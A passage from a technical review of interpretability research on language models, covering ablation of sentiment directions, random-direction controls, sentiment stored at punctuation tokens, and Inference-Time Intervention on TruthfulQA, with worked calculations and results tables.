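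The drawback is that the edit also reaches the last token in the last layers, where the model has already worked out its answer. If the DAS direction overlaps there with the difference between the output weights for "Positive" and "Negative", the edit deletes part of the answer itself. Some overlap would not be surprising, since DAS looks for directions with a strong effect on the output. (Removing the direction only at commas avoids this problem, and it still lowered accuracy, though by less.)

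### How much of the ability was lost

A model that guesses between two equally common labels is right half the time, so only the accuracy above 50% reflects any ability to tell the classes apart. On SST, the share of that ability lost is

(100 − 62) / (100 − 50) = 38/50 = 76%,

which is the figure in the abstract of the 2023 preprint. The same calculation for IMDB gives 43/50 = 86%. Put differently, a model that knew the answer for 24% of the SST texts and tossed a coin for the rest would score 24 + 76/2 = 62%.

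The 50% floor is right for IMDB, where half the reviews belong to each class. For SST, the floor depends on the mix of positive and negative texts left after the selection. If 60% of them were positive, a model that answered "Positive" every time would score 60%, and a fall from 100% to 62% would be a loss of 38/40, or 95%, of the accuracy above the floor.

The 100% baseline reflects the selection of texts the model already classified correctly, not the model's normal accuracy. When every starting answer is correct, every changed answer counts as a loss. Suppose a model classifies 83 of 100 texts correctly, and an edit flips a tenth of its answers at random. On all 100 texts, it loses 8.3 correct answers and gains 1.7, so accuracy falls by 6.6 points. On the 83 selected texts, the same edit lowers accuracy by 10 points. Selection therefore makes the damage look larger, but it can't explain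 the gap between the DAS direction and the random ones, because Tigges and colleagues tested them on the same texts.

The two SST measures also show that the removal did not affect all texts equally. Shrinking every logit difference by 71% would have changed no signs and left accuracy at 100%, but 38% of the answers changed. The model may have started to favour one label, in which case most of its errors would be on texts of the other class, but the average logit difference and overall accuracy can't show whether this happened.

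### Is the direction necessary?

Based on these figures, Pythia-2.8b needs the sentiment direction for most, but not all, of its performance on reviews it would otherwise classify correctly. Without the direction, it still does better than chance on both datasets.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that representations spread over several components, or self-repair, may account for what their experiments leave unexplained. An experiment in the preprint supports the idea that one direction doesn't hold all the relevant information. They swapped activations at the adjective and the verb in GPT-2 small's circuit for the toy reviews. Swapping along the sentiment direction alone flipped 58.3% of the answers, compared with 97% when they swapped along all directions.

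Removing the DAS direction may leave plenty of sentiment information that a classifier, or the model itself, could still read from other directions. The effect of removing this direction therefore doesn't necessarily support a claim about sentiment information in general.

Some methods try to remove everything that a linear classifier could use to detect a concept. Iterative nullspace projection trains a classifier, removes its direction, and repeats this on what is left. *LEACE* (2023) reports that 20 rounds on BERT, an earlier language model, removed hundreds of dimensions without fully erasing part-of-speech information. Removing that much makes it hard to attribute any change in the model's behaviour to the concept. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) warns that the iterative method also removes other information, and recommends two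 more targeted alternatives.

One of these, mean projection, removes the component along the difference-in-means direction for a concept with two classes, which gives both classes the same average activation. The other, LEACE, provably removes all linear information about the concept, and for two classes it also needs to remove only one dimension. Neither guarantee applies to a direction found by DAS, so the surviving 62% and 57% could come from sentiment information that the edit did not remove.

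### The trouble with random directions

Removing random directions changed the SST results by less than 1%. This seems to show that the effect is specific to sentiment, although removing a random direction also changes the activation much less than removing the sentiment direction does.

Pythia-2.8b represents each token with 2,560 numbers, so a random direction accounts on average for 1/2,560, or 0.04%, of an activation's squared length. The variance along a direction determines how far mean ablation moves a typical activation, and a random direction accounts on average for the same fraction of the total variance. A direction along which texts differ systematically can account for far more. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), directions fitted to annotated states of mind accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance,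 while random directions accounted for between 0.049% and 0.259% on average. In each case, the fitted direction accounted for more variance than any of 500 random ones.

The control shows that Pythia-2.8b can tolerate losing at least some directions. It does not test whether an equally large removal unrelated to sentiment would do as much damage as removing the sentiment direction.

Researchers who remove a random direction as a control can at least check that this changes the model's output. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction associated with a response pattern it calls derailing at all 80 layers of a model. In two runs of 50 test items, the number of derailing responses fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23 but changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses. The random removal therefore affected the model,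 though it may still have been a smaller change than removing the derailing direction.

### Matching the size of the change

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed a set of emotion directions, rather than a sentiment direction, from two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They used 7,417 texts, each labelled with one of eight emotions. For each emotion, they computed the average activation and subtracted the mean of the other seven averages. The eight vectors add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. This emotion space contains 41% to 59% of the squared length of a sentiment direction fitted to labelled reviews or tweets, compared with about 1% or less for a random seven-dimensional space.

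They removed the whole space at one middle layer, at the tokens of the text being classified, and compared this with removing random seven-dimensional spaces. They measured each edit by its energy, the squared length of the change divided by the squared length of the original activation. The table shows the results for 600 tweets from TweetEval, half positive and half negative.

| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
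|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no edit | 87.17% | 87.50% |
| Full emotion removal: accuracy lost | 9.33 points | 9.67 points |
| Full emotion removal: energy | 4.66% | 8.10% |
| Random removal: accuracy lost | 0.78 points | 0.46 points |
| Random removal: energy | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Reduced emotion removal, matched to random energy: accuracy lost | 3.17 points | 1.56 points |
| Excess loss over random removal | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |

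At equal energy, emotion removal is three to four times as damaging as random removal. Without energy matching, it appears 12 to 21 times as damaging, but it also changes the activations 6 to 23 times as much.

To match the energy, Khan and colleagues reduced the emotion removal instead of enlarging the random one. For each text, they removed only a fraction β of the component in the emotion space:

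new activation = x − β × (component of x in the emotion space).

The squared length of this change is proportional to β², so matching the average energies in the smaller model requires β² ≈ 0.77/4.66, or β ≈ 0.41. In the larger model, β ≈ 0.21. The matched edit leaves about 59% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 79% in the larger one. If β is the same for both tweets, two tweets that differed by 10 along some emotion direction still differ by about 6 in the smaller model and 8 in the larger.

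The matched experiment therefore tests specificity: a change in the emotion space does more harm than an equally large change in a random direction. But most of the information in the emotion space remains, so the small excess losses aren't evidence that the model can work without that space. Full removal is the relevant test of whether it can.

Even the full removal may understate how much the models depend on sentiment information, because layers before the edit can already have copied it from the tweet to later tokens, which Khan and colleagues did not edit. Tigges and colleagues avoided this problem by editing every token at every layer.

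The statistical evidence is mixed. Khan and colleagues tested two versions of the emotion space in two models on two datasets. They had denoised the second version by removing the main pattern of variation in neutral texts. Running eight tests makes a false positive more likely, so they applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven, and so on. After correction, all four TweetEval p-values were still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the two for the larger model were close to it, at 0.042 and 0.048. A stricter set of confidence intervals excluded zero only for the smaller model. The researchers call the analysis exploratory because they had already inspected these tweets in earlier work.

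None of the four effects remained significant after correction on SST-2, the version of SST with two labels. For the original emotion space, the excess losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, or about four reviews in 600. Full removal had lowered accuracy by only 1.50 and 4.17 points on a separate SST-2 sample, so a smaller edit left little damage to detect. These losses are far smaller than the 38-point loss in Pythia-2.8b, but the experiments differ in the model, the direction, the number of layers edited and the selection of texts.

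### Stronger comparison directions

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) instead matches the energy by enlarging the random edit. It tests a direction that separates images from text in Chameleon-7B, a model that processes both. The real direction had an effect of 15.2 points, while 20 random directions with the same energy averaged −1.9 points, and none came close to the real one.

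Enlarging the random edit keeps the real removal complete, but the random edit is then no longer a removal. In Qwen2.5-3B, it would have to be about 4.8 times as large to match the full emotion removal. Multiplying a removal by 4.8 turns a component of 1 into −3.8, which reverses its sign and makes it larger. If even this edit does little damage, the control is very convincing, but if it does more, the cause is hard to identify.

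A third option is to compare with directions along which activations naturally vary a lot. *SteerCheck* (2026), which examines controls for steering experiments, notes that ordinary random directions preserve "nothing but scale" and tests two alternatives. The first picks random directions among the eight along which activations vary most. The second takes the differences between matched pairs of examples, flips the sign of about half of them at random, and averages the result. This keeps the data and the method but breaks the consistent connection with the label. The resulting direction can still point partly along the real one, which makes this control harder to interpret.

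Random-direction controls can fail in Llama and Qwen models, where a few coordinates have enormous values. According to *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), if researchers draw random directions in proportion to the variance of the activations, nearly all of them line up with those few coordinates, so the comparison cannot distinguish one direction from another. The paper proposes rescaling every coordinate to the same variance first.

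The Qwen2.5 models seem likely to have this problem. Khan and colleagues found that a single direction accounts for more than 99% of the variance of neutral texts at the layers they edited, so nearly all random directions drawn in proportion to variance would be close to it. Khan and colleagues recommend data-based controls as a next step and say their results hold only against ordinary random directions.

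### Steering with the emotion directions

Khan and colleagues also added directions at the same layers, pushing each activation by 1%, 2.5% or 5% of its length. They formed a valence direction by subtracting the average of the four negative emotion directions from that of the four positive ones. They compared it with the sentiment direction fitted to labelled texts and with 50 random directions. For each direction, they measured the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative", and took half the difference in this value between pushing one way and pushing the other. The table gives the results for a 5% push.

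| Model and dataset | Valence, original | Valence, denoised | Sentiment | Strongest of 50 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, SST-2 | 0.101 | 0.799 | 1.185 | 0.219 |
| 3B, SST-2 | 0.342 | 1.208 | 2.326 | 0.473 |
| 0.5B, TweetEval | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.398 | 0.187 |
| 3B, TweetEval | 0.276 | 1.214 | 1.305 | 0.590 |

Every push here has the same size, so differences in energy can't explain the differences in effect. The sentiment direction had the largest effect in every case. The denoised valence direction always had a larger effect than the strongest random direction, but the original valence direction never did.

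That last result seems odd given the ablations, where removing the original emotion space reduced accuracy at least as much as removing the denoised one. The likely reason is that the ablations removed all seven dimensions, which together contain a good part of the sentiment direction in both versions, whereas steering added only the valence direction. That direction's cosine similarity with the sentiment direction is only 0.04 to 0.23 in the original space, but 0.55 to 0.72 after denoising.

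In the smaller model, the denoised valence direction shifted the answer twice as far on SST-2 as on TweetEval. Yet fully removing the denoised emotion space lowered performance by only 0.83 points on SST-2, compared with 8.67 on TweetEval. So these directions can shift the answer on SST-2's film reviews, even though the model seems to rely on them very little at that layer.

### The valence axis in three larger models

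In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) reported larger losses on SST-2 than Khan and colleagues, who set out to extend his comparison with random directions. Radwan wrote about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, with some help from a language model. He averaged the activations within each category and took the direction along which the nine averages vary most. Finding this valence axis requires no positive or negative labels.

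Radwan then set the component along the axis to zero at every token and layer and measured accuracy on 872 SST-2 reviews. As a control, he did the same with three random directions in each model.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Average loss for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.96% | 82.45% | 5.5 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.40% | 68.58% | 15.8 | 0.88 |
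| Qwen3-8B | 87.61% | 50.46% | 37.2 | 0.08 |

Radwan describes the random directions as matched in magnitude, but this means the vectors have the same length, which doesn't affect a removal. The effect depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction. A random direction in Llama-3-8B accounts on average for 1/4,096 of the activation's squared length, and the valence axis may account for many times more. The control therefore has the same weakness as the one in Pythia-2.8b.

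The reported significance is also less impressive than it looks. Radwan divides each loss by the standard deviation of the random results, which gives at least 12 for every model and 196 for Qwen3-8B. But three random results are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. If the random losses follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be six times the estimate, which would reduce the 12 to about 2. The 196 would still be around 30, so the small sample doesn't undermine the Qwen3-8B result.

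A more basic issue is that these accuracies come from a logistic regression classifier, not from the models' own answers. Radwan trained the classifier on unedited activations and then applied it to the edited ones. The results therefore show that the classifier fails without the valence axis, but not that the models would answer differently.

Zero ablation can also break such a classifier by shifting its input. If both classes normally have values far from zero along the axis, setting the value to 0 can move every review to the same side of the classifier's threshold. The classifier then gives them all the same label and scores about 50%, even if the rest of the activation still contains plenty of sentiment information. Either this failure or a real loss of sentiment information could explain Qwen3-8B's 50.46%. Mean ablation, or retraining the classifier on edited activations, would help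 distinguish the two.

Radwan attributes the large loss to Qwen3-8B concentrating the axis in its last few layers, with no earlier copy to use instead. But he gives a relative depth of 0.86 both for block 23, which he used in the ablation, and for block 31, where the axis worked best in a separate search, so it isn't clear how late the edited layer was.

Radwan's steering results give another reason for doubt. Adding the valence axis changed the sentiment of generated text in the Llama and Mistral models, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.45 between the size of the push and the sentiment of the output. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, which had the largest ablation losses, the correlation was close to zero. Radwan attributes this to differences in training between the model families. The axis may also be easy to read in the Qwen models but have little effect on the text they generate, since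 only the steering experiment measured generated text.

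## Sentiment stored at commas, full stops and nouns

Tigges and colleagues found that models store sentiment at words that express it, such as "loves" or "horrible", and also at tokens that have none of their own, such as a comma, a full stop or the word "movie". The models then use the sentiment stored at these neutral tokens, a pattern the paper calls the summarization motif. Removing the sentiment direction at every token shows that Pythia-2.8b relies on it, but not which tokens the model gets the sentiment from.

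### How sentiment reaches a neutral token

Attention heads make this possible. At each token position, a head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. These weights are the attention pattern. The head also computes a value vector from the residual stream at each position. It takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, applies another linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

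In "Jack loves parties, and joins them", an attention head in an early layer can attend mostly to "loves" from the comma. The residual stream at the comma then contains the information that Jack's attitude is positive. At the end of the text, a head in a later layer can get the sentiment by attending to the comma instead of "loves". The comma has to come after the sentiment word because a head cannot attend to later text.

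Developers add a special token to each of BERT's input texts and train the model to store the information a classifier needs in that token. GPT-2 and Pythia have no such token, and nobody trained them to summarize clauses at commas.

### The toy-review circuit in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes "I thought this movie was perfect, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is" with a word like "great". They used path patching, which replaces what one component passes to another and leaves every other route through the model unchanged. Working backwards from the output, they identified nine attention heads that are mostly responsible for the completion.

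The model appears to use sentiment stored at the second "movie" as well as sentiment read directly from the adjective and the verb. Three of the nine heads mainly read the adjective and the verb directly at the last token. Three others, in layers 6 and 7, copy sentiment from those two words to the second "movie". Two heads in layers 8 and 9 read it from there at the last token, and one more reads both "movie" and the adjective.

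The stored copy has a small but measurable effect in these short reviews. When the researchers patched the path from the two main writing heads through two of the reading heads, the logit difference changed by 7% and 4%. They found no such effect at other token positions.

To test the sentiment direction's role, they patched the circuit's activations at the adjective and the verb. Patching along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3% of the answers and changed the logit difference by 54.8%. Patching along all directions flipped 97% of the answers and changed the logit difference by 75%. These figures are consistent if a 50% change produces a tie, since an average change just above 50% would then flip slightly more than half of the answers, and one of 75% would flip nearly all of them. The sentiment direction accounts for 73% of the full change in logit difference (54.8/75) and 60% of the flips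 (58.3/97).

So most of what the circuit takes from the two sentiment words lies along one direction. But the patch was at those words, so it doesn't measure how much of the sentiment stored at the second "movie" lies along that direction.

### Swapping phrases and punctuation in the mood stories

Storing sentiment is more useful in the mood stories because the sentiment words are further from the end. In one story, Carl hates parties and Jack loves them ("Jack loves parties, and joins them whenever possible"). An invitation to a gala follows, and the story ends with "Jack feels very". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model tested that could complete these stories correctly.

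In this model, sentiment information often passes through more than one intermediate token before it affects the answer. Heads at the last token mostly attend to the repeated name ("Jack") and to "feels", and heads at those two tokens attend to the comma after "Jack loves parties". Some heads do both, which is possible because a head in a later layer can read what a head in an earlier layer has stored. Names, like punctuation, can therefore store sentiment.

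Tigges and colleagues then measured how much of the effect passes through the punctuation:

1. Run the model on a story, and record the attention patterns and the value vectors.
2. Run it on the same story with the two characters' preferences exchanged, and record the value vectors again.
3. Return to the first story. Hold every attention pattern at its value from step 1, and replace the value vectors at chosen positions with those from step 2.
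4. Measure how far the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous" has moved.

Replacing the value vectors in the phrases before the commas, such as "Jack loves parties", lowered the logit difference by 38%. The value vectors at the commas and full stops were kept at their original values, because the new phrases would otherwise have changed what the model stored at the commas, and the measured drop would have included both effects. Replacing only the value vectors at the two commas and two full stops lowered the logit difference by 37%, though the 2023 preprint attributes the same 37% to the commas alone. Replacing all value vectors lowered it by 75%.

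Half of the effect (37/75) therefore seems to pass through four punctuation marks. But the 37% change from the punctuation alone is too small to reverse the answer on either of the two scales the paper may be using. On the scale used for the toy reviews, a tie is 50%. The percentages here may instead be plain fractions of the original logit difference, which would put a tie at 100%. The second reading seems more likely, since the same experiment produced changes of up to 181% in other models.

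The patch also replaced whole value vectors, not just their component along the sentiment direction, so the result shows that the positions matter but not that the direction does.

### Why the researchers froze the attention patterns

Changing the value vectors in one layer changes the residual stream that later layers use to compute their attention patterns. Later heads might then give the altered commas less weight. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5 to both "loves" and the comma, and each has a value of +1, so the weighted total is 1. If a patch changes the comma's value to −1 and the weights stay fixed, the total falls to 0. If the weights shift to 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the comma seems to matter very little. Freezing the attention patterns prevents this shift, so the result reflects only the content that the heads copy.

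Freezing the attention patterns also leaves part of the mechanism untested. To answer correctly, Pythia-2.8b has to use Jack's comma and not Carl's. The frozen patterns supply that choice from the original run, so the experiment can't show how the model finds the right comma, or whether it would still use that comma after its sentiment changes. In a normal run, the model might use "loves" instead when the comma conflicts with it, and the 37% would then overstate how much the answer depends on punctuation. Changing the sentiment might also redirect attention in a way that adds to the effect, in which case 37% would be too low.

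### The same experiment in other models

The published paper repeats the mood-story experiment in six more models. The numbers are percentage decreases in the logit difference. The last two columns show the summed effects of the two partial patches and the ratio of the punctuation effect to the phrase effect.

| Model | All values | Phrases only | Punctuation only | Sum of the two parts | Punctuation ÷ phrases |
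|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | 75 | 38 | 37 | 75 | 1.0 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 152 | 46 | 68 | 114 | 1.5 |
| Mistral-7b | 155 | 16 | 100 | 116 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-2b | 152 | 68 | 42 | 110 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-7b | 120 | 42 | 52 | 94 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-1.8b | 181 | 71 | 72 | 143 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-7b | 145 | 32 | 36 | 68 | 1.1 |

Punctuation matters in every model tested, not only Pythia-2.8b, but the size of its effect relative to that of the phrases varies widely. Punctuation has six times the effect of the phrases in Mistral-7b and less than two thirds of their effect in Gemma-2b.

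Pythia-2.8b is the only one of the seven models in which the effects of the two partial patches add up to the effect of replacing everything. In the other six, replacing everything does more than the two patches combined, and in Qwen-7b it does more than twice as much. This is probably because the stories express each preference twice. The words "and joins them whenever possible" follow the comma, and neither partial patch seems to have covered them. These words express sentiment themselves and could also store what came before. The two patched parts may also work together, so that changing one has little effect while the other still contradicts it. "Half" is therefore a fair description of Pythia-2.8b but not of models in general.

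### The effect of distance

Tigges and colleagues suspected that stored sentiment matters more when the words expressing it are further from the end of the text. They shortened the preference sentences to the form "John loves parties." and inserted irrelevant text after each one, for example about John's red hat and bicycle rides. They compared the effect of patching the full stops with that of patching the phrases before them.

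| Irrelevant tokens inserted | Full-stop effect ÷ phrase effect | Full stops' share of the two effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

With 22 tokens inserted, the full stops have 15% more effect than the phrases. The ratio between the two effects rises steadily as more tokens are inserted, but Tigges and colleagues call this only a first step. They report only the ratios, which would rise whether the full stops' effect grew or the phrases' effect shrank.

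The inserted text also contains full stops. If the patch included them, it changed more positions in the longer stories, which would raise the ratio even if distance had no effect. This could explain the jump between 0 and 10 tokens better than the later increases, if the longer insertions did not contain more sentences.

The starting ratio of 0.29 is also far below the same model's ratio of 1.0 on the original stories, which have commas and second clauses. How much the model depends on punctuation therefore varies with the story's wording as well as its length. Twenty-two tokens is a short distance, and the experiment doesn't show whether the trend continues over a page of text.

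### Removing sentiment at the commas of real reviews

The SST experiment uses real sentences and removes information rather than swapping it, as the mood-story experiment did. Tigges and colleagues used the same texts as in their whole-text ablation but edited only the activations at commas, in every layer. In one run they set the component along the DAS direction to its average. In another they replaced the whole activation with the average comma activation for that layer.

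| What they removed | Decrease in logit difference | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, every token | 71% | 38 points |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 18% | 18 points |
| Whole activation, commas only | 17% | 19 points |

The second comma edit removed the differences between commas along all 2,560 dimensions of the activation. It did hardly more damage than removing the sentiment direction alone, which suggests that nearly all the information the model uses at commas for this task lies along that direction.

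The comparison also makes it less likely that the DAS direction works through a dormant pathway. Replacing comma activations with their average, which involves no optimisation, lowered accuracy by about as much as intervening on the DAS direction did.

The two edits have similar average effects, but the published figures don't show whether they caused errors on the same reviews. Replacing the whole activation could also remove some information that helps and some that misleads, with little net effect. The larger edit lowered the logit difference slightly less (17% against 18%), which is weak evidence of this, although a difference of 1 point may well be noise.

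It is also unclear whether commas are special. Any token after a sentiment word can store that sentiment, including "the" and "of". Tigges and colleagues don't report removing the direction at an equal number of other neutral tokens, so commas may be just one of many places that store it. On the other hand, they used whatever commas the reviews contained. Some must come before any sentiment word or in the middle of a phrase, where an edit would do little.

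### Does "nearly half" of the effect pass through commas?

In the preprint's abstract, Tigges and colleagues attribute nearly half of the 76% loss in above-chance accuracy to the commas, and give the commas' part as 36%. The 36% is 18/50, the share of all above-chance accuracy. As a share of the direction's effect, the commas account for

18/38 = 47% by accuracy, but 18/71 = 25% by logit difference.

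"Nearly half" is right for accuracy but wrong for the logit difference. The two can differ this much because accuracy changes only when a logit difference crosses zero. Suppose four reviews have logit differences of 0.5, 3.5, 7 and 9 in favour of the correct answer, an average of 5. Removing the direction at commas lowers each by 1, or 20% of the average, and flips only the first answer. Removing it everywhere lowers each by 4, or 80% of the average, and flips the first two. In this example, the commas account for half of the errors but only a quarter of the change in the logit difference.

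The logit difference is the better measure of how much sentiment information passes through commas, because it does not depend on how many reviews the model classifies by a narrow margin. A quarter is the more cautious estimate, and it applies only to reviews with at least one comma, since removing the direction at commas has no effect on reviews without them.

Neither share can be read as a part of the whole, because the same sentiment may be available both at a comma and at the word it came from. Removing one copy can then have little effect while the other remains. Removing the direction everywhere except at commas would show how far the sentiment at commas is enough on its own, but Tigges and colleagues don't report this test.

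### Are these positions sufficient or necessary?

The mood stories test whether the values stored at the punctuation are sufficient to change the answer. In Pythia-2.8b, new values there moved the answer part of the way while the phrases still expressed the old sentiment, but did not reverse it on average. In Mistral-7b, new values at the punctuation alone produced a 100% change, which is at least a tie. The punctuation is therefore partly sufficient to change the answer, to a degree that depends on the model, and only with attention held fixed.

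The evidence that the commas are necessary comes from the SST ablations. Pythia-2.8b still classified 82% of the reviews correctly without the sentiment direction at commas, and 81% without anything specific to each comma, so the commas were necessary for about one review in five. These ablations did not freeze the attention patterns, so the model could still use other tokens to compensate, and the loss is what remained after any compensation. That makes the result more relevant to normal behaviour than the mood-story figures.

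The mood-story patch targets these positions without isolating the sentiment direction, and the SST ablation only removes the direction there. No experiment swaps the sentiment component at commas alone while leaving attention free to change. Such a swap would test whether the stored value is sufficient by itself. The SST ablations also come from a single model.

### Later tests on logical reasoning

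Models store both sentiment and information about whether a statement is true at punctuation. Chauhan and Geiger (2024) reported in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* that GPT-2 small fine-tuned on logic puzzles gathers crucial information about facts and rules at full stops.

*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025), a larger study, tested necessity and sufficiency explicitly in GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma-2 2B. It used puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", with true, false or unknown as the possible answers. All three models initially performed close to chance, so the researchers fine-tuned them, which raised their accuracy to 93–96%.

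Chauhan and colleagues tested whether punctuation was necessary by setting the whole activation at every full stop and question mark to zero in one layer. They tested whether it was sufficient by setting all the other activations to zero instead. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, but only in the first layer of DeepSeek. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of those three.

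The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence of summarization than it seems. In the last five layers, the question mark alone is both necessary and sufficient. But the prompts end with the question, so the model probably produces its answer from the question mark's position. In the last layers, any model's output depends almost entirely on the final position, whatever token is there.

Results for the full stops alone are more informative but harder to interpret. Zeroing their activations breaks GPT-2's performance in layers 0 to 4. In layer 4, however, the model answers well when every token except the question mark is zeroed, including the full stops. The question mark must already contain enough information by then, so lost information can't fully explain the harm from zeroing only the full stops. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the remaining ordinary tokens "dilute" the question mark. When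 they kept the full stops at zero and gradually restored the other tokens, accuracy fell. A model that does worse with more of its normal activations is in a very unnatural state, which is the usual danger of zero ablation.

They also found high accuracy when they kept only the full stops in layer 7, and suggest that information moves from there to the question mark. This is puzzling, because the full stops come before the question in the prompts as described. GPT-2 computes the activation at a full stop only from the text up to that point, so that activation can't depend on the question.

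Their swapping experiment, which doesn't set activations to zero, provides better evidence. They took the activation at the first full stop in one puzzle, after "Ben is purple", and used it to replace the activation at the full stop after "Dave is nice" in another. Then they asked the model whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, the answer matched the new sentence in just over 20% of cases in most layers but about 60% in layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked in layer 4. In both models, swapping the words of the sentence stopped working at around the layer where swapping the full stop worked best, as one would expect if the model copied the content from the words to the full stop at about that layer. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect.

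Chauhan and colleagues propose that models with short context windows, which can process less text at once, rely more on punctuation. Tigges and colleagues had speculated that storage might matter more as context windows grow. Comparing the three models can't settle the question. DeepSeek has the longest window (16,000 tokens, against 8,000 for Gemma and 1,000 for GPT-2) but shows a stronger effect than Gemma. The researchers also trained the models differently, updating all of GPT-2's weights but using a lighter method for the other two.

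The result for Gemma does not contradict the sentiment experiments, in which an earlier Gemma model of similar size showed a 42% change from punctuation alone. That model had no special training, and its task was to track a character's mood rather than apply a rule. Together, the findings suggest that a model's use of punctuation depends on the task.

A cruder approach is to delete the tokens from the text. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues report in *LLM-Microscope* that removing commas, articles and other common words lowers scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and on BABILong-4k, which tests the use of facts scattered through a long text. Scores fell even when they removed only irrelevant tokens. This fits the idea that models store context at such tokens. But deletion also makes the text less like what the models were trained on, which may explain some of the drop.

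None of these experiments shows what form the stored information takes. The activations at a comma might contain the clause's sentiment already worked out, or copies of the words from which later layers can work it out. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a finer edit, which replaces a single word within the activations at the full stop after a five-item list or a pair of short sentences. A similar edit could change "loves" to "hates" in the activations at the full stop after "Jack loves parties" and test whether the stored sentiment also changes.

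## Steering answers towards truth during generation

The sentiment experiments mostly scored a model's choice between a few words. Making a model more truthful means changing what it writes over a whole answer, which is closer to ordinary use but harder to score. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, ITI, which adds truth-related directions to the outputs of a few dozen attention heads at every token of the answer.

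### The TruthfulQA benchmark

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. A model trained on web text may have learned the popular answer (seven years of bad luck). To make the benchmark hard, Lin, Hilton and Evans tested questions on GPT-3 and removed the ones it consistently got right. This left 437 questions, and they used what they had learned to write another 380.

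An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is a truthful answer to every question. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether answers were informative. The best GPT-3 setup gave truthful answers 58% of the time, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. For a person with internet access, the figures were 94% and 87%.

The main score in the ITI experiments multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, which can differ from the share that are both. GPT-3's answers were true 58% of the time and informative 63% of the time, so its product would be 37%, but only 21% were both. The product overstates this share for a model that answers some questions falsely and declines to answer the rest.

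### How ITI works

Li and colleagues split TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. The method then goes as follows:

1. Run each pair through the model and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear probe on four fifths of the pairs to tell true answers from false ones, and measure its accuracy on the remaining fifth.
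3. Rank the heads by this accuracy and keep the best K.
4. For each of these heads, take the difference-in-means direction θ, scaled to length 1, and the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along it.
5. While the model writes an answer, add ασθ to the head's output at every token.

If x is the residual stream before a layer's attention heads, a is a head's output and Q is the matrix that maps this output into the residual stream, the residual stream after the heads is

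x + Σ Q(a + ασθ),

where the sum runs over the heads in the layer, and θ is zero for heads outside the top K. The added part never depends on the input. In effect, ITI adds one fixed vector to the residual stream in every layer that contains a selected head, and a developer can store these vectors permanently in the model's weights.

LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads. The best classified 83.3% of the validation pairs correctly, while many did no better than chance. Li and colleagues tried different values of K and α on 81 questions and chose K = 48 and α = 15. For most other experiments, they found the heads and directions on one half of the questions, tested on the other half, then swapped the halves.

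A push of fifteen standard deviations is very large. If true and false answers are equally common and each give normally distributed values with the same spread, a probe accuracy of 83.3% means that the class averages are about 1.4 overall standard deviations apart. The push is then roughly eleven times that difference, and the ratio would be larger in heads with less accurate probes. It moves the selected heads' outputs far outside their normal range, though the residual stream moves less in relative terms because each head contributes only a small part of it.

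### Results on early models

The table shows the 2023 results for LLaMA-7B and for two early chat models built on it, Alpaca and Vicuna. The LLaMA-7B methods used only 5% of the questions for training or as examples in the prompt. The informativeness column is the combined score divided by the share of true answers.

| Model and method | True × informative | True | Informative (calculated) | Multiple-choice accuracy |
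|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% | 97% | 25.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the questions | 36.1% | 47.1% | 77% | 24.2% |
| LLaMA-7B, example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 100% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA-7B + ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% | 89% | 25.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, example answers + ITI | 51.4% | 53.5% | 96% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 99% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca + ITI | 65.1% | 66.6% | 98% | 31.9% |
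| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% | 93% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna + ITI | 74.0% | 88.6% | 84% | 38.9% |

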